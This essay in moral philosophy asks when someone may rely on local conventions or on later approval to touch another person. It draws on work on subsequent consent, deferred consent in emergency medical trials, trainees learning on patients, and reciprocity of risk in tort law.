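Suppose that where she comes from, a man who stands still and smiles while someone reaches for his arm has agreed to the touch. Here, people stand still and smile when they are embarrassed. She can't hold the man to her home convention, because he is in his own town and has no reason to know what his smile would mean in hers. The signal therefore fails PUBLICITY.

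Now suppose that he holds out his elbow from habit, that this counts as an invitation here, and that the newcomer guesses as much after seeing it done once. A resident would have permission to touch his arm, but the newcomer may not, even though her guess is correct. In the main version of Bolinger's theory, a signal gives permission only to someone whose evidence makes it rational to rely on it, given how bad a mistake would be. (In a milder version, which Bolinger also mentions, she would have permission but would be to blame for not checking.) A touch on the arm doesn't require much evidence, so a few more mornings in the market square might be enough.

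Signals that a newcomer sends without knowing what they mean are a harder case. In Bolinger's example, a visitor named Adele accidentally bids at an auction. Bolinger holds her to the bid unless the auctioneer can tell that she doesn't understand. If each stranger's ignorance cancelled the signal, nobody could rely on a raised hand, and the auctioneer would have to guess who was bidding. By the same reasoning, if a newcomer raises her hand in a way that locally invites a hug, a resident who has no idea that she is new is permitted to hug her.

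This doesn't fit well with the reasons for the two conditions. It was fair to hold the car owner to their words because they could be expected to know what they were saying and could easily have said nothing. Adele can't be expected to know what raising her hand means if she has just walked in. She also can't easily avoid the signal, because someone who doesn't know which gestures matter would have to avoid all of them, or leave, whereas someone who knows that a raised hand is a bid can just keep their hand down. Bolinger's demand that strangers learn the conventions or announce their ignorance is reasonable for an auction, which Adele was free to stay out of, but less reasonable for a refugee or anyone else who has to live in the town before they can learn how it works.

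A case from Simons suggests a better way to treat people who don't know a convention. A recent immigrant who has never seen a doctor goes to one, not realising that an examination involves being touched, and strongly objects to having her blood pressure taken. The staff aren't liable if they could not reasonably have known. But Simons doesn't claim that she consented. He thinks that someone who reasonably relies on consent that was never given acts properly but still wrongs the other person. This view protects the staff without treating the patient as having agreed. Bolinger would object that it leaves the staff gambling with her rights. But little is at stake when the act is minor, and for grave acts Bolinger already demands a stronger signal, which a stranger is much less likely to give by accident. Excusing people who could not have known would therefore weaken the convention rather little.

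Suppose half the families in a town come from a region where holding out an elbow invites a touch, and half from a region where it means nothing. The elbow then fails PUBLICITY in the town as a whole, because residents can't reasonably expect one another to know what it means. Bolinger accepts that the larger and more varied a community is, the fewer signals everyone in it knows, until perhaps only very formal ones are left. People in such a town have to ask more often. Two people can also settle on signals of their own, as old friends do, but they first have to talk about it or make some mistakes.

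Now suppose nine in ten residents know the signal. PUBLICITY is presumably satisfied, because most people know the signal and can expect others to know it. The remaining tenth now count as inviting touches without knowing it. Their ignorance protects them only if others can detect it, and longtime residents who never learned the custom may not look like strangers.

Bolinger treats groups differently from individuals. A new minority in a region can establish its own practice and has some claim on its neighbours to accommodate it, but exempting every solitary stranger would only unsettle the local conventions. Oddly, this makes a newcomer's claim to patience depend on how many people from her home town have moved to the region too. Numbers do matter for which conventions a town should have, but they seem to matter much less to whether one woman can fairly be said to have agreed to a hug.

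### Whom the conventions suit

One might also object that conventions tend to suit the people who made them. The newcomer had no part in shaping this town's customs, and some residents may have had little more. Bolinger considers conventions on which a woman's "no" to sex means "convince me", and a lack of fierce resistance means yes. Such a convention could be common and widely understood, and so pass PUBLICITY, but it fails BURDENS because resisting is difficult and can be dangerous, and no one's interest in signalling consent that way is strong enough to justify demanding resistance. A man who relies on the convention therefore has no permission, even if everyone he knows taught him that he does.

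BURDENS works well where avoiding the signal is dangerous, but it helps less against small impositions. Suppose people in the town greet young women with a hug and older men with a nod, and count standing within reach as agreement. A woman can avoid any one hug by stepping back. Avoiding all of them, for life, would mean skipping parties or getting a reputation for being cold, while the men give up nothing. Bolinger's lifetime measure includes that burden, but someone still has to judge whether it is undue, and the people who enjoy the hugs are likely to think it isn't. The courts' test has a similar weakness, since what is "generally acceptable" may be what the people who do most of the touching find acceptable.

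Power makes this worse. Geisinger describes a cocktail waitress who puts up with a customer's groping because she needs the tips. She is willing in the sense that American tort law uses, but Geisinger argues that the customer should still be liable, because he uses her for his own ends and relies on norms that put women at a disadvantage. Bolinger would reach much the same result by denying that her silence signals consent, since the customer knows that objecting would cost her tips. Bolinger's answer is less secure if the waitress is inwardly willing, because it leaves open whether willingness is enough by itself, while Geisinger would hold the customer liable either way.

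Pluralistic ignorance can also keep a convention going when hardly anyone wants it. Residents who dislike the arm touch still know what a held-out elbow means, and few will say they mind. The newcomer could watch carefully, ask around, and learn the custom perfectly, yet still join in something most residents would be glad to give up.

Bolinger thinks bad conventions change when the people who rely on them, even in good faith, face consequences for their mistakes. Bolinger would therefore hold those people accountable even when they aren't to blame. A newcomer has less invested in a custom she has just learned than the residents do, so it should be easier for her to drop it when someone flinches. But she will also struggle to tell a custom people resent from one they merely follow without enthusiasm.

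## Whether approval afterwards can justify the act

Suppose the newcomer touches the man's arm without asking. No custom covers it and he gave no signal, but he tells her afterwards that he doesn't mind. Most people would consider the matter closed, though it is less clear whether his answer makes the touch permissible or he is just overlooking a small wrong. Philosophers call consent to something already done "subsequent consent", and most who have written about it doubt that it can make an act permissible in the way prior consent does.

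### A bet on later agreement

The idea that later approval can justify an act comes from debates about paternalism. In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for that person's welfare. Parents' restrictions on their children are a common example. In 1972, Gerald Dworkin described such restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognize they were wise. He called this later recognition "future-oriented consent" and treated it as a limit on parental power, since it rules out restrictions that the child will never come to accept.

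Carter extended the idea to adults and based the whole justification on consent. According to Van De Veer's (1979) account of the theory in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, the person can consent before or after the interference. It is even enough that the person would consent afterwards if asked, or on learning some relevant fact. Carter excluded consent that the interferer produces by distorting the person's preferences, as a brainwasher would.

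Dworkin and Carter both wrote about people who act for someone else's good. A mother who makes her son learn to swim takes a risk for his benefit. The newcomer takes a risk mostly for her own benefit, since she learns from a mistake while the man only puts up with it. A theory that justifies the mother's act would need a further argument to justify the newcomer's.

### Not minding

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, offers a more general argument that doesn't depend on the act being for the other person's good. Everyone agrees that prior consent can make an act permissible, and Chwang argues that each objection to subsequent consent applies either to both kinds of consent or to neither.

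Critics had usually taken subsequent consent to be gratitude. Chwang thinks this is a mistake, because being grateful for something involves wanting it, and consenting to it doesn't. A host who invites a guest he dislikes, for example, consents to the visit without wanting it. Being glad of something isn't the same as consenting to it either. If a prankster throws your bag in the river, and neither of you knew that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside, you may be delighted at how things turned out and still demand payment for your ruined belongings.

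Chwang treats not minding an act as consent to it. A person who doesn't mind gives up any claim to compensation, even if they would rather the act hadn't happened. For example, a graduate student cited an unpublished draft of Chwang's in a dissertation and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish to see the draft cited but didn't mind, and said so. Having no attitude towards an act doesn't count as not minding it, so an owner who never learns that a stranger napped in his bed has not consented to the nap.

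On this view the man could find the touch unpleasant and still consent to it afterwards by waving it off.

### Four objections to consenting late

Van De Veer objects that the idea is incoherent. Someone who has a right keeps it until they give it up, so it is "surpassingly mysterious" how consent given on Tuesday could remove a right they had on Monday. Chwang replies that there is nothing mysterious about deciding afterwards not to press a claim. That is true, but the man can give up a claim to compensation only if he has one, and he presumably has one because the touch wronged him. If he had agreed beforehand, he would have no claim. So what Chwang describes looks much like forgiveness, a comparison Chwang finds intriguing but doesn't insist on. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg also thought that subsequent consent was mostly forgiveness, and he rejected it for that reason, because forgiving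 someone makes sense only if there is something to forgive.

Another difficulty is that subsequent consent can depend on chance. If lightning kills the man a second after the touch, he will never consent to it, and Van De Veer finds it odd that the morality of the touch should depend on whether lightning strikes. Chwang replies that if we judge acts by what actually happens, prior consent is also open to chance, since a doctor may be relying on a forged consent form. If we instead judge acts by what the agent could reasonably expect, the doctor did nothing wrong, and neither did someone who had excellent reason to expect consent that never came. Chwang thinks critics apply different standards to prior and subsequent consent.

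The parallel holds, but neither standard helps a learner much. If the act's rightness depends on what the man later thinks or says, the newcomer can't tell as she reaches out whether she is acting rightly. If it depends on a reasonable expectation of consent, then, as Chwang accepts, the later consent itself plays no part in justifying the act. The newcomer has little basis for such an expectation, and if she already had good evidence that he wouldn't mind, she would have less need to try.

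Chwang's best example of a safe expectation is John Stuart Mill's case of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. An officer has no time to warn him, so he seizes the man and pulls him back. The officer can be fairly sure that the man will agree once he hears about the bridge. But according to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the rescue would not become wrong if the man condemned it. If that is right, the danger and the man's ignorance of it justify the rescue, whatever he says later.

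A third worry is that people could manufacture the approval they need. A brainwasher could do anything to anyone and then make them consent. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff raised a related problem about people who approve of something, come to regret it, and may change their minds again. Chwang points out that people also waver before an act, and that their latest opinion doesn't always count most. A sober "no" yesterday counts for more than a drunken "yes" today, and an opinion held before brainwashing counts for more than one held after it. Children whom a cult has raised to share its values never had an earlier opinion. In their case, Chwang holds that consent has no force if it came about in a way that bypassed their reasoning, but leaves it to others to work out exactly which causes are acceptable.

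Many cases in ordinary social life fall in between. If the newcomer touches the man's arm every morning for a month, he may stop minding because he has got used to it, or because objecting has come to seem pointless. She has helped to produce the attitude that would justify her, though without bypassing his reasoning, and it would be strange if she could justify the first touch by repeating it.

The most serious objection concerns rape. Chwang imagines a Don Juan who has sex with women who refuse him, because he has good reason to think each will change her attitude afterwards. Chwang first suggests that we may be picturing women who are glad afterwards, which isn't consent. If a woman had merely ceased to mind, Chwang says, Don Juan was "arguably" permitted to go ahead. Few readers will accept that, and Chwang doesn't rely on it. The main reply is that if a woman agreed yesterday but refuses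 now, a man who proceeds rapes her, yet nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless. In sex, refusing outweighs having consented at some other time, whereas someone who has agreed to sell their Beatles albums for $50 has less freedom to back out.

This reply works only where somebody has refused. If Don Juan chose women who were asleep and had neither consented nor refused, there would be no refusal to outweigh their later attitude. Chwang says that sex needs special rules, and could add one for this case, but each added rule makes it look more as though the lack of prior consent is what made the act wrong.

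### Where each side is stronger

Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, borrows an example from Kasachkoff. If someone steals your property and you later approve, your approval doesn't turn the theft into borrowing. Gunderson adds that rights of this kind protect people by making others hold back. They would protect us poorly if anyone could act first and wait to see whether we consented. This is a strong argument against letting learners rely on later consent as a general rule, since any learner could say that consent might still come.

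Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, describes a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and tells the surgeon not to do any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon has seriously wronged the patient. In a second version, the patient is upset, but not enough to press charges, and after a few years he no longer minds. Chwang's view seems to imply that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which Sun finds implausible.

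Chwang could reply that the patient refused, and that a clear refusal before surgery outweighs an attitude he gradually adopts years later. That reply would defend the theory against this example, but the theory would then explain less about when subsequent consent does count. The reply also distinguishes the patient's case from the newcomer's, in which the man has refused nothing and the stakes are tiny.

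In *It's Good to be Autonomous*, Witmer-Rich (2011) compares theories of consent in criminal law and argues that whether later approval can matter depends on what consent is for. Mill valued people's choices because he thought each person is the best judge of their own interests. If that is why consent matters, a person's judgment afterwards should count for more than their judgment before, just as you can judge a film better once you have seen it. But if consent matters because it gives people control over what happens to them, approval afterwards comes too late to give them that control.

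British and American criminal law follows the second line. A victim's later consent is no defence, and does not even reduce a completed offence to an attempt. Witmer-Rich found a rare exception in a Georgia case from 1908. A man had ridden somebody's mule without permission, and the owner let him choose between being whipped and paying. He paid, but the state still prosecuted him. The appeal court overturned the conviction because the owner had acquiesced, but stressed that this exception could apply only to private wrongs over property.

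Chwang is most persuasive about cases like that of the mule's owner, who could settle his own grievance. When the only thing at stake is whether one person minds, it seems fussy to insist that the student wronged Chwang and Chwang forgave him, or that the newcomer owes the man something after he has told her it's fine. Perhaps there is no complaint about a very small act until somebody minds. The critics are stronger on whether the newcomer was entitled to act. She can't cite the man's answer as her permission, because she didn't have it yet when she reached out.

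His answer can change what she may do next. If he says "Do that whenever you like", he consents in advance to later touches, though only on his own arm. Nobody in this dispute finds prior consent of that kind puzzling.

### Relying on approval when one could have asked

The philosopher Jason Chen takes a position between the two sides. He argues that even if Chwang is right that a patient's later consent can make a medical intervention permissible, a doctor who could have asked first but relied on later consent is still to blame. The doctor can only guess whether the patient will consent, and acting on that guess puts the patient at an unreasonable risk of being disrespected as a person. Someone who endangers others while drunk is likewise to blame even if nobody gets hurt.

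This view is attractive because it lets us judge the doctor without first deciding whether later consent can make an earlier act permissible. If the patient does consent, the operation may turn out to have been permissible, but the doctor took the same risk either way. If silent willingness is enough for permission, someone who borrows your mug without caring whether you agree is in much the same position, because they may have had permission but still risked acting without it.

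Chen's argument is about doctors, for whom asking is nearly always little trouble compared with what is at stake. It applies less well to the newcomer, because a single light touch based on a reasonable guess may not expose the man to an unreasonable risk. She is more clearly to blame if she could have held out her hand and waited but chose not to give him the chance to decline.

Feinberg would replace the bet on later consent with an inference about what the person would say now if they could answer. An agent who infers this carefully but gets it wrong has still acted in good faith, whereas someone who bets on later consent and doesn't get it has, on the later-consent theory, violated the other person's rights. Feinberg would let the inference stand in for consent only if the evidence is very strong, there is no time to ask, and acting seems necessary to prevent substantial harm. An unconscious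 patient who is bleeding to death may well meet these conditions. The newcomer's case meets none of them, because she knows very little about the man, he is awake and standing in front of her, and nothing bad will happen if she doesn't touch him.

### Enrolling patients before asking them

Someone whose heart has stopped can't agree to join a trial, and the treatment may be useless by the time anyone finds a relative. Emergency researchers therefore use deferred consent, in which they enrol the patient at once and later ask the patient or a relative for consent to continue. In *Attitudes Towards Clinical Research in Acute Illness*, Bentzer, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) summarise the conditions for such research in the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement on research ethics. The illness that prevents people from consenting must be a necessary feature of the group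 under study. The research must also be likely to benefit the participant or involve only minimal risk and burden. If researchers can't reach a representative and can't wait, they may begin, but they must seek consent without undue delay to keep the participant in the study.

Chwang mentions that subsequent consent might justify emergency research. In practice, later consent justifies less than that. INCEPTION, a Dutch trial, compared ordinary resuscitation with a technique that circulates the patient's blood through a machine outside the body. According to *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026), the deferred consent covered the use of patients' data. When a patient died before anyone could ask, Dutch law waived consent. The emergency and an ethics board's approval justified starting the research, and a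 relative's later refusal did not undo that justification. Chwang's theory would better fit a trial in which the doctors had acted wrongly towards exactly those patients who later objected.

Some researchers no longer seek consent afterwards. Peddle, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials*, defend a Canadian trial of blood transfusions given before patients reach hospital. The trial enrols patients without consent, notifies them or their families, and lets them opt out of further data collection. Peddle and colleagues point out that many such patients die or remain unable to decide, and that ambulance crews would have to follow the rest into hospital to ask them. If a patient opts out, the researchers keep the data they already have.

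### What patients and the public say

Between March 2024 and January 2025, Eussen and colleagues surveyed people who had been through the INCEPTION trial. They sent out 38 questionnaires and got 32 back. Of those who replied, 26 (81.3%) agreed that enrolling the patient without prior consent had been appropriate, and three disagreed. Several mentioned the value of research or the difficulty of asking for consent during a resuscitation.

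Only nine of the 32 respondents had been patients. The others were relatives, and a relative's approval, whenever it is given, is not the patient's consent. The researchers had 105 potential respondents but could not reach many of them, often because the contact details were out of date. Three survivors were too disabled to complete the questionnaire. In 57 of the 88 cases at the participating hospitals, the patient had died before anyone could ask for consent. The researchers heard from eight of those families, and two disapproved. Eight families are too few to generalise from, but the survey mostly missed the people with perhaps the most reason to object.

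Those who did reply were looking back about four and a half years, and seven said they hadn't been aware of the trial. One widow recalled that staff did tell her, "but it didn't really register", because her husband had already died. Whether most people approve or disapprove may also depend on the trial. Eussen and colleagues cite a study of a stroke trial in which most participants disapproved of deferred consent, and a later study in which 87% of those interviewed found it acceptable in such trials.

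Surveys of the general public are larger, but respondents have to imagine an emergency. Bentzer and colleagues had a polling company present hypothetical scenarios to a representative panel in Sweden in 2020 and 2023. About half of those invited took part. Of these 2,086 people, 82% said they would definitely or probably join an emergency trial that had to start before anyone could consult their representative. In surveys elsewhere, between 50% and 96% of respondents favoured deferred consent, depending partly on how risky the research seemed.

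Americans were less willing when the question was about a particular trial. Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial*, used Facebook and Instagram to advertise a trial of a clotting treatment for badly injured patients in the areas around 52 hospitals. The advertisements reached 11.8 million people, and 17,206, or roughly one in 700, answered a web survey. Asked whether they would want to be in the trial if they were severely injured and couldn't consent, 60.6% said yes, 15.2% said no and 21.1% didn't know. The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not hold for everyone who saw the advertisements, and are even less likely to hold for people who avoid social media.

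A polling firm surveyed 1,000 adults in Canada to help design the transfusion trial. Peddle and colleagues report that 40% accepted alternatives to prior consent outright, 36% said it would depend on factors such as the severity of the injury and the risk, and 23% were opposed. Trust in medicine doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because 80% of respondents thought clinical trials on people were necessary.

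### Approving a policy and consenting to one's own case

The American survey also asked whether the trial should take place in the respondent's community, and 88% said yes, compared with 60.6% who wanted to be in it themselves and 55.8% who would want a family member in it. Stephens and colleagues suggest that people may value their own freedom of choice above what is best for the community, or that they became more accepting as they went through the questions, which always came in the same order. Either way, thinking that a practice should exist does not amount to agreeing to undergo it.

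About 2,600 respondents didn't want to be in the trial, but the researchers received only four requests to opt out. People who would refuse if asked may never object, so it is a mistake to take an absence of complaints for agreement, whether in a large trial or in a learner's smaller ones.

A majority can't consent for the minority either. If 82% of Swedes would join an emergency trial, nearly one patient in five might not want to, and doctors can't tell which patients those are. A good ethics board may decide that the research is valuable enough, and the patients' prospects poor enough, to go ahead, but it has to justify that decision on grounds other than the patient's consent.

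### What the newcomer lacks

Emergency researchers may go ahead without consent because a set of safeguards partly makes up for its absence. Canadian policy lists six conditions. There must be a serious threat that needs immediate action, a realistic prospect of direct benefit, and a risk that is either no greater than that of standard care or justified by the potential benefit. The patient must be unable to decide, the researchers must have tried diligently and failed to find someone who can decide for the patient in time, and they must know of no earlier instruction to the contrary, such as a refusal of blood. An ethics board checks all this before the trial begins.

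The newcomer can meet the last condition. If the man's sister has told her that he hates being touched, she should not touch his arm. She can also keep the touch light. But she can't claim that there was no time to ask, and what she learns mainly benefits her. People seem to care who benefits. In a South African survey, *The acceptability of delayed consent for prehospital emergency care research*, about 68% of respondents were willing to be in a study without giving consent if it offered them a direct benefit, but only 49% were willing if it might just help others in future.

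The researchers also tell people what they have done. In the Canadian trial, patients get a bracelet with a web address at the scene, a letter when they reach hospital and another about a month later. The man on the street may never learn that the greeting was partly an experiment. The newcomer could tell him that she is new and wasn't sure of the custom. That would at least let him correct her, though it would also put him under some pressure to say he didn't mind.

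She has no good substitute for the ethics board. Its members don't depend on the results, whereas she judges her own reasons and wants to find them good enough. Peddle and colleagues also want researchers to count withdrawals and reconsider the whole procedure if too many patients opt out. Nobody keeps such a count in a town. If she tries the touch on twenty residents and eight dislike it but tell no one, each will think of it as a single awkward greeting.

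## How much others may be made to bear for someone's learning

The newcomer has no ethics board to consult, so she has to weigh the risk to the man against the possible benefit to others herself. Rough numbers, even invented ones, help her see who would be harmed by her mistakes.

Risk analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by its severity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a chance p that the man will welcome her hand on his arm. If he does, he gains b, and if he doesn't, he suffers h. Either way she learns something, which is worth v to everyone but him, meaning her and the people she greets later.

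On average the man gains p × b and loses (1 − p) × h. If only he counts, she should act when the gain is at least as large as the loss, which works out as:

p ≥ h / (b + h)

If everyone counts, v goes on the side of the gains and the threshold drops:

p ≥ (h − v) / (b + h)

Suppose a welcome touch does the man 1 unit of good (b = 1), an unwelcome one does him 4 units of harm (h = 4), and the lesson is worth 1 unit to others (v = 1). She then needs to be 80% sure that he will welcome the touch if only his interests count, but 60% is enough if everyone's do.

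| Chance of welcome | Average result for the man | Average result for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

Between 0.6 and 0.8, the trial is good for people in general but bad for him. If she goes ahead at 0.7, early recipients bear a burden so that later ones can benefit.

The value of the lesson, v, would be zero if she already knew how he would react, because she would learn nothing by trying. It also grows with the number of people she will greet afterwards. For someone who plans to stay thirty years, v could reach 4, and the threshold that counts everyone would then be zero. Under that threshold, she could touch people who would almost certainly hate it, as long as enough others benefited from what she learned.

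She doesn't know p, the chance of success, either. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that people hardly ever know the probabilities they act on, outside textbook cases like dice and coin tosses. They simplify by treating much of what is likely as settled. How far they should simplify depends on the stakes. Someone who has just checked a revolver may say they know it is empty, yet reasonably refuse to let anyone point it at their head and pull the trigger. A rough guess is enough for a touch on the arm. But if a mistake would be 99 times as bad as a success would be good, the man's threshold is 0.99, and no newcomer can tell a 99% chance from a 95% one.

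### Why consent is not one more quantity

Adding up gains and losses in this way ignores who gains and who loses. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* raises this objection to maximising expected utility, the general theory behind the calculations above. On that theory, a large enough advantage to one person always justifies a disadvantage to another, and taking a risk for some gain is morally no different from exposing someone else to it for the same gain. But most people see a great difference between tasting an unfamiliar mushroom and secretly putting it in a neighbour's soup.

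Those who treat consent as a constraint hold that some acts are wrong without it, however much total benefit they bring. Suppose an operation would do 1,000 units of harm to an unwilling patient and teach surgeons something that brings later patients 2,000 units of benefit. If only the total mattered, the surgeon should operate, even if the patient is certain to end up worse off. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, rules this out by making the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

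The constraint applies even when the patient's welfare is the only thing being weighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* asks why doctors should need consent even when insisting on it damages the patient's own health. One answer is that the decision belongs to the patient. Sun's surgeon reshaped a nose against instructions, and the patient was delighted. The surgeon may well have been more than 80% sure of the result, but he still had no right to do it.

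A critic could say that this favours the person in front of us over people we can't see. Hansson describes a similar puzzle. One chemical gives five in a thousand people a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can tell who its victims are. Another raises leukaemia from ten cases in a thousand to fifteen, and nobody can tell which five it caused. Societies spend far more to save identified people than statistical ones, though the suffering is the same. The man is an identified person, while the later residents whom the newcomer would greet better are statistical. But a defender of the constraint need not care more about the man. The newcomer would be doing something to him, whereas by holding back she only fails to do the others a small favour.

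A constraint against imposing any risk without consent would be absurd, since driving to work and cooking for guests both endanger other people. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep a right against risk without forbidding ordinary life. The right might apply only above some level of risk, or it might apply at every level but sometimes be outweighed by other considerations. On either view, the constraint is strict for surgery and weak for a touch on the arm. The touch can still be a burden, and when neither custom nor consent covers it, someone has to justify imposing it on that particular person.

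### Patients on the learning curve

Doctors have also debated how much patients should bear for a trainee's learning. Few of us would want to be a doctor's first lumbar puncture patient, but every doctor who performs the procedure had one. Kant held that we should treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. The philosophers Le Morvan and Stock argue that medical training can't meet this standard, because doctors can learn some skills only by practising on live patients, and so some patients serve merely as means to a trainee's education.

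Brecher (2006), in *Why the Kantian ideal survives medical learning curves; and why it matters*, replies that this confuses Kant's ideal with individual choice, when it concerns the laws that rational people would give themselves. Anyone who rationally seeks treatment accepts whatever medicine can't do without, including doctors who are still learning. The argument is persuasive about patients in general, who can't consistently want skilled surgeons and object to surgeons ever having been beginners. But it doesn't explain why a particular patient should be the one the beginner practises on.

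One could also say that the trainee wants to help the patient as well as to learn, and so doesn't treat the patient *merely* as a means. Le Morvan and Stock think this may be true of the trainee but not of the supervisor, who could have done the procedure but gave it to the trainee. The newcomer has no supervisor, so she fills both roles. If she would have greeted the man this way anyway, what she learns is a by-product, but if she picked him out to see what would happen, she looks more like the supervisor.

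As a trainee, the surgeon Atul Gawande practised on other people's relatives, but when his own son needed follow-up for a heart defect, he insisted on a senior doctor. He concluded that patients will refuse trainees if given the choice, so doctors have to steal their experience. Chiong, in *Justifying Patient Risks Associated With Medical Education* (2007), rejects this, arguing that hospitals can't teach young doctors to respect consent by training them in ways that depend on evading it, and that patients may mind being deceived more than being practised on. Chiong wants a justification that a doctor could give to the patient directly.

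Chiong's own justification rests on what all patients could want together. If every doctor cared only about the patient at hand, trainees would never perform a procedure while someone more experienced was available. They would end up learning it later, unsupervised, on patients who had nobody better, and everyone's care would suffer. I might like my doctor to think only of me while yours also thinks of my future care, but I can't expect you to agree to that. Chiong concludes that patients have a duty to take part in training, and compares it to charity, where people have considerable freedom over when and how they give. For example, a woman with a history of sexual abuse may refuse an intimate examination by a student and accept other procedures.

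Countries differ widely in how much say they give patients over being used for teaching. Gray (2025), in *How to Balance Patient Rights, Safety and Choice of Provider*, criticises New Zealand, which requires informed consent to teaching and counts the training of qualified junior doctors as teaching. Of the seven countries Gray compares, Australia requires consent only for medical students, and Britain requires it without defining teaching. The United States and Ireland present teaching as a benefit that patients may decline, and Malaysia's code doesn't mention it.

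Gray, who trains doctors in Wellington, thinks that New Zealand's rule on consent to teaching is unworkable because it is unclear what counts as teaching. The Health and Disability Commissioner has held that a junior doctor who operates with a supervisor on hand is being taught. On Gray's reading, the same doctor is not being taught if the supervisor is out of the room, so the patient would have a right to refuse the supervised operation but not the unsupervised one, which is riskier. In another case, a fifth-year student helped to resuscitate a premature baby because the junior doctor was busy. Nobody had asked the mother, who was in the last stage of labour, and the student was upset about it afterwards. Waiting for her consent would have put the baby at more risk.

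Gray would still require consent when an interaction is purely for teaching, such as a student's practice examination of an anaesthetised woman. When a trainee is providing care, Gray thinks it is enough that the trainee gives their name, role and level of training and the patient agrees to their involvement. Patients could refuse, but that right is worth much less to someone whose only alternative is to go untreated, and Gray admits that public hospitals often can't offer patients anyone else.

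Gray is most convincing about who bears the burden of training doctors. About 35% of New Zealand adults have private health insurance, and private specialists there train no junior doctors, so people who can pay can avoid being treated by trainees. Some 43% of the country's registered doctors qualified abroad after practising on patients there, which Gray calls "free loading". Even if everyone agrees that somebody has to be the first patient, it matters a good deal whether it's always the same sort of person.

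The newcomer can use Chiong's argument only in part. A town benefits when people who move there learn how to behave, and residents who want considerate neighbours can't demand that newcomers never make mistakes. But a trainee's patients get treatment, usually with an expert nearby, while the man gets a greeting he could have had without the touch. She needs a better reason why he should accept the remaining risk.

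### Risks that people return

The best-known account in law is a theory of when people who cause accidents should pay. Fletcher (1972) argues in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that we have to bear the risks we all impose on one another, but that anyone injured by a greater or different kind of risk has a right to compensation. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other compensation for a collision unless one flew carelessly. A pilot who crashes onto a house does owe the householder compensation, because the householder posed no such risk to pilots. Fletcher bases this on the principle that each of us is entitled to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

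The rival approach, which Fletcher calls the paradigm of reasonableness, leaves the loss with the victim whenever the risk was worth taking for society as a whole. This amounts to applying the 0.6 threshold and giving the man no compensation when the trial goes badly. Fletcher (1986) later described reciprocity as Kantian and reasonableness as utilitarian in *This Week's Citation Classic*.

Reciprocity fits ordinary social life fairly well. Residents often misjudge one another, and the man doesn't know what the newcomer minds either. He may ask what her rent is, or hug her. If his blunders are likely to be about as frequent and unpleasant as hers, they are like the two pilots. If she experiments on purpose, or keeps touching people where residents would have stopped, she is more like the person in Fletcher's example who brings an unruly horse into a city full of household pets.

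Fletcher also excuses ignorance of local practice. In one case, a man sounded his horn in thick fog to warn a tug that was heading for the shore. The tug's captain had arranged for a signal to guide him in, mistook the horn for that signal, and ran aground. Fletcher thinks we can't expect people to learn every local custom before they sound a horn. The excuse spares the man from paying but, in principle, leaves the victim's right intact. The person affected by the newcomer's honest mistake would keep their right too.

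Fletcher's theory is about who pays for harm, and he says explicitly that a court need not forbid a risk just because it is unequal. The theory therefore can't settle whether the newcomer may touch the man's arm. At most, it implies that if she imposes more risk than she accepts, she shouldn't expect him to bear the loss.

Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, doubts that anyone can apply the theory, because risks don't come sorted into kinds. If I keep an ocelot, which can pounce from above, and you hang heavy safes over the pavement, we might both count as imposing "risks from above". Described more narrowly, the risks have nothing in common. Likewise, the man's question about the newcomer's rent offsets her touch if the kind is "awkward intrusions", but not if it is "touching people". Hurd also denies that a risk wrongs anyone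 if it never leads to harm and they never hear of it. Keiser's partly loaded gun suggests otherwise, but Hurd's view is plausible for slight risks. If the man enjoys the touch, it would be odd for him to complain that he might not have.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to care about reciprocity in itself, and argues that two other considerations override it: which party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. These are simpler to apply to a learner. The newcomer could easily have kept her hand at her side, the man had no warning, and most of the benefit goes to her and to people she meets later. On both counts, she should bear the burden of a mistake as far as possible.

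### A fair system, or fair prospects

Sven Ove Hansson's own answer to the problem of paralysis is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but this right is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, I let you drive past my house because you let me drive past yours, and we both benefit from being able to drive. This improves on the 0.6 threshold by requiring that the person exposed come out ahead over time, so a benefit to others is not enough.

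It is hard to say what the system is. If it consists of newcomers trying out greetings on long-standing residents, the man gains little from it. If it is the general practice of being patient with people who don't yet know the rules, he has probably gained a lot, as a child, as a new employee and as a guest of his wife's family. A learner can nearly always describe the system broadly enough to find that the man benefits. Also, nobody keeps a system of greetings equitable the way courts and insurers do for traffic.

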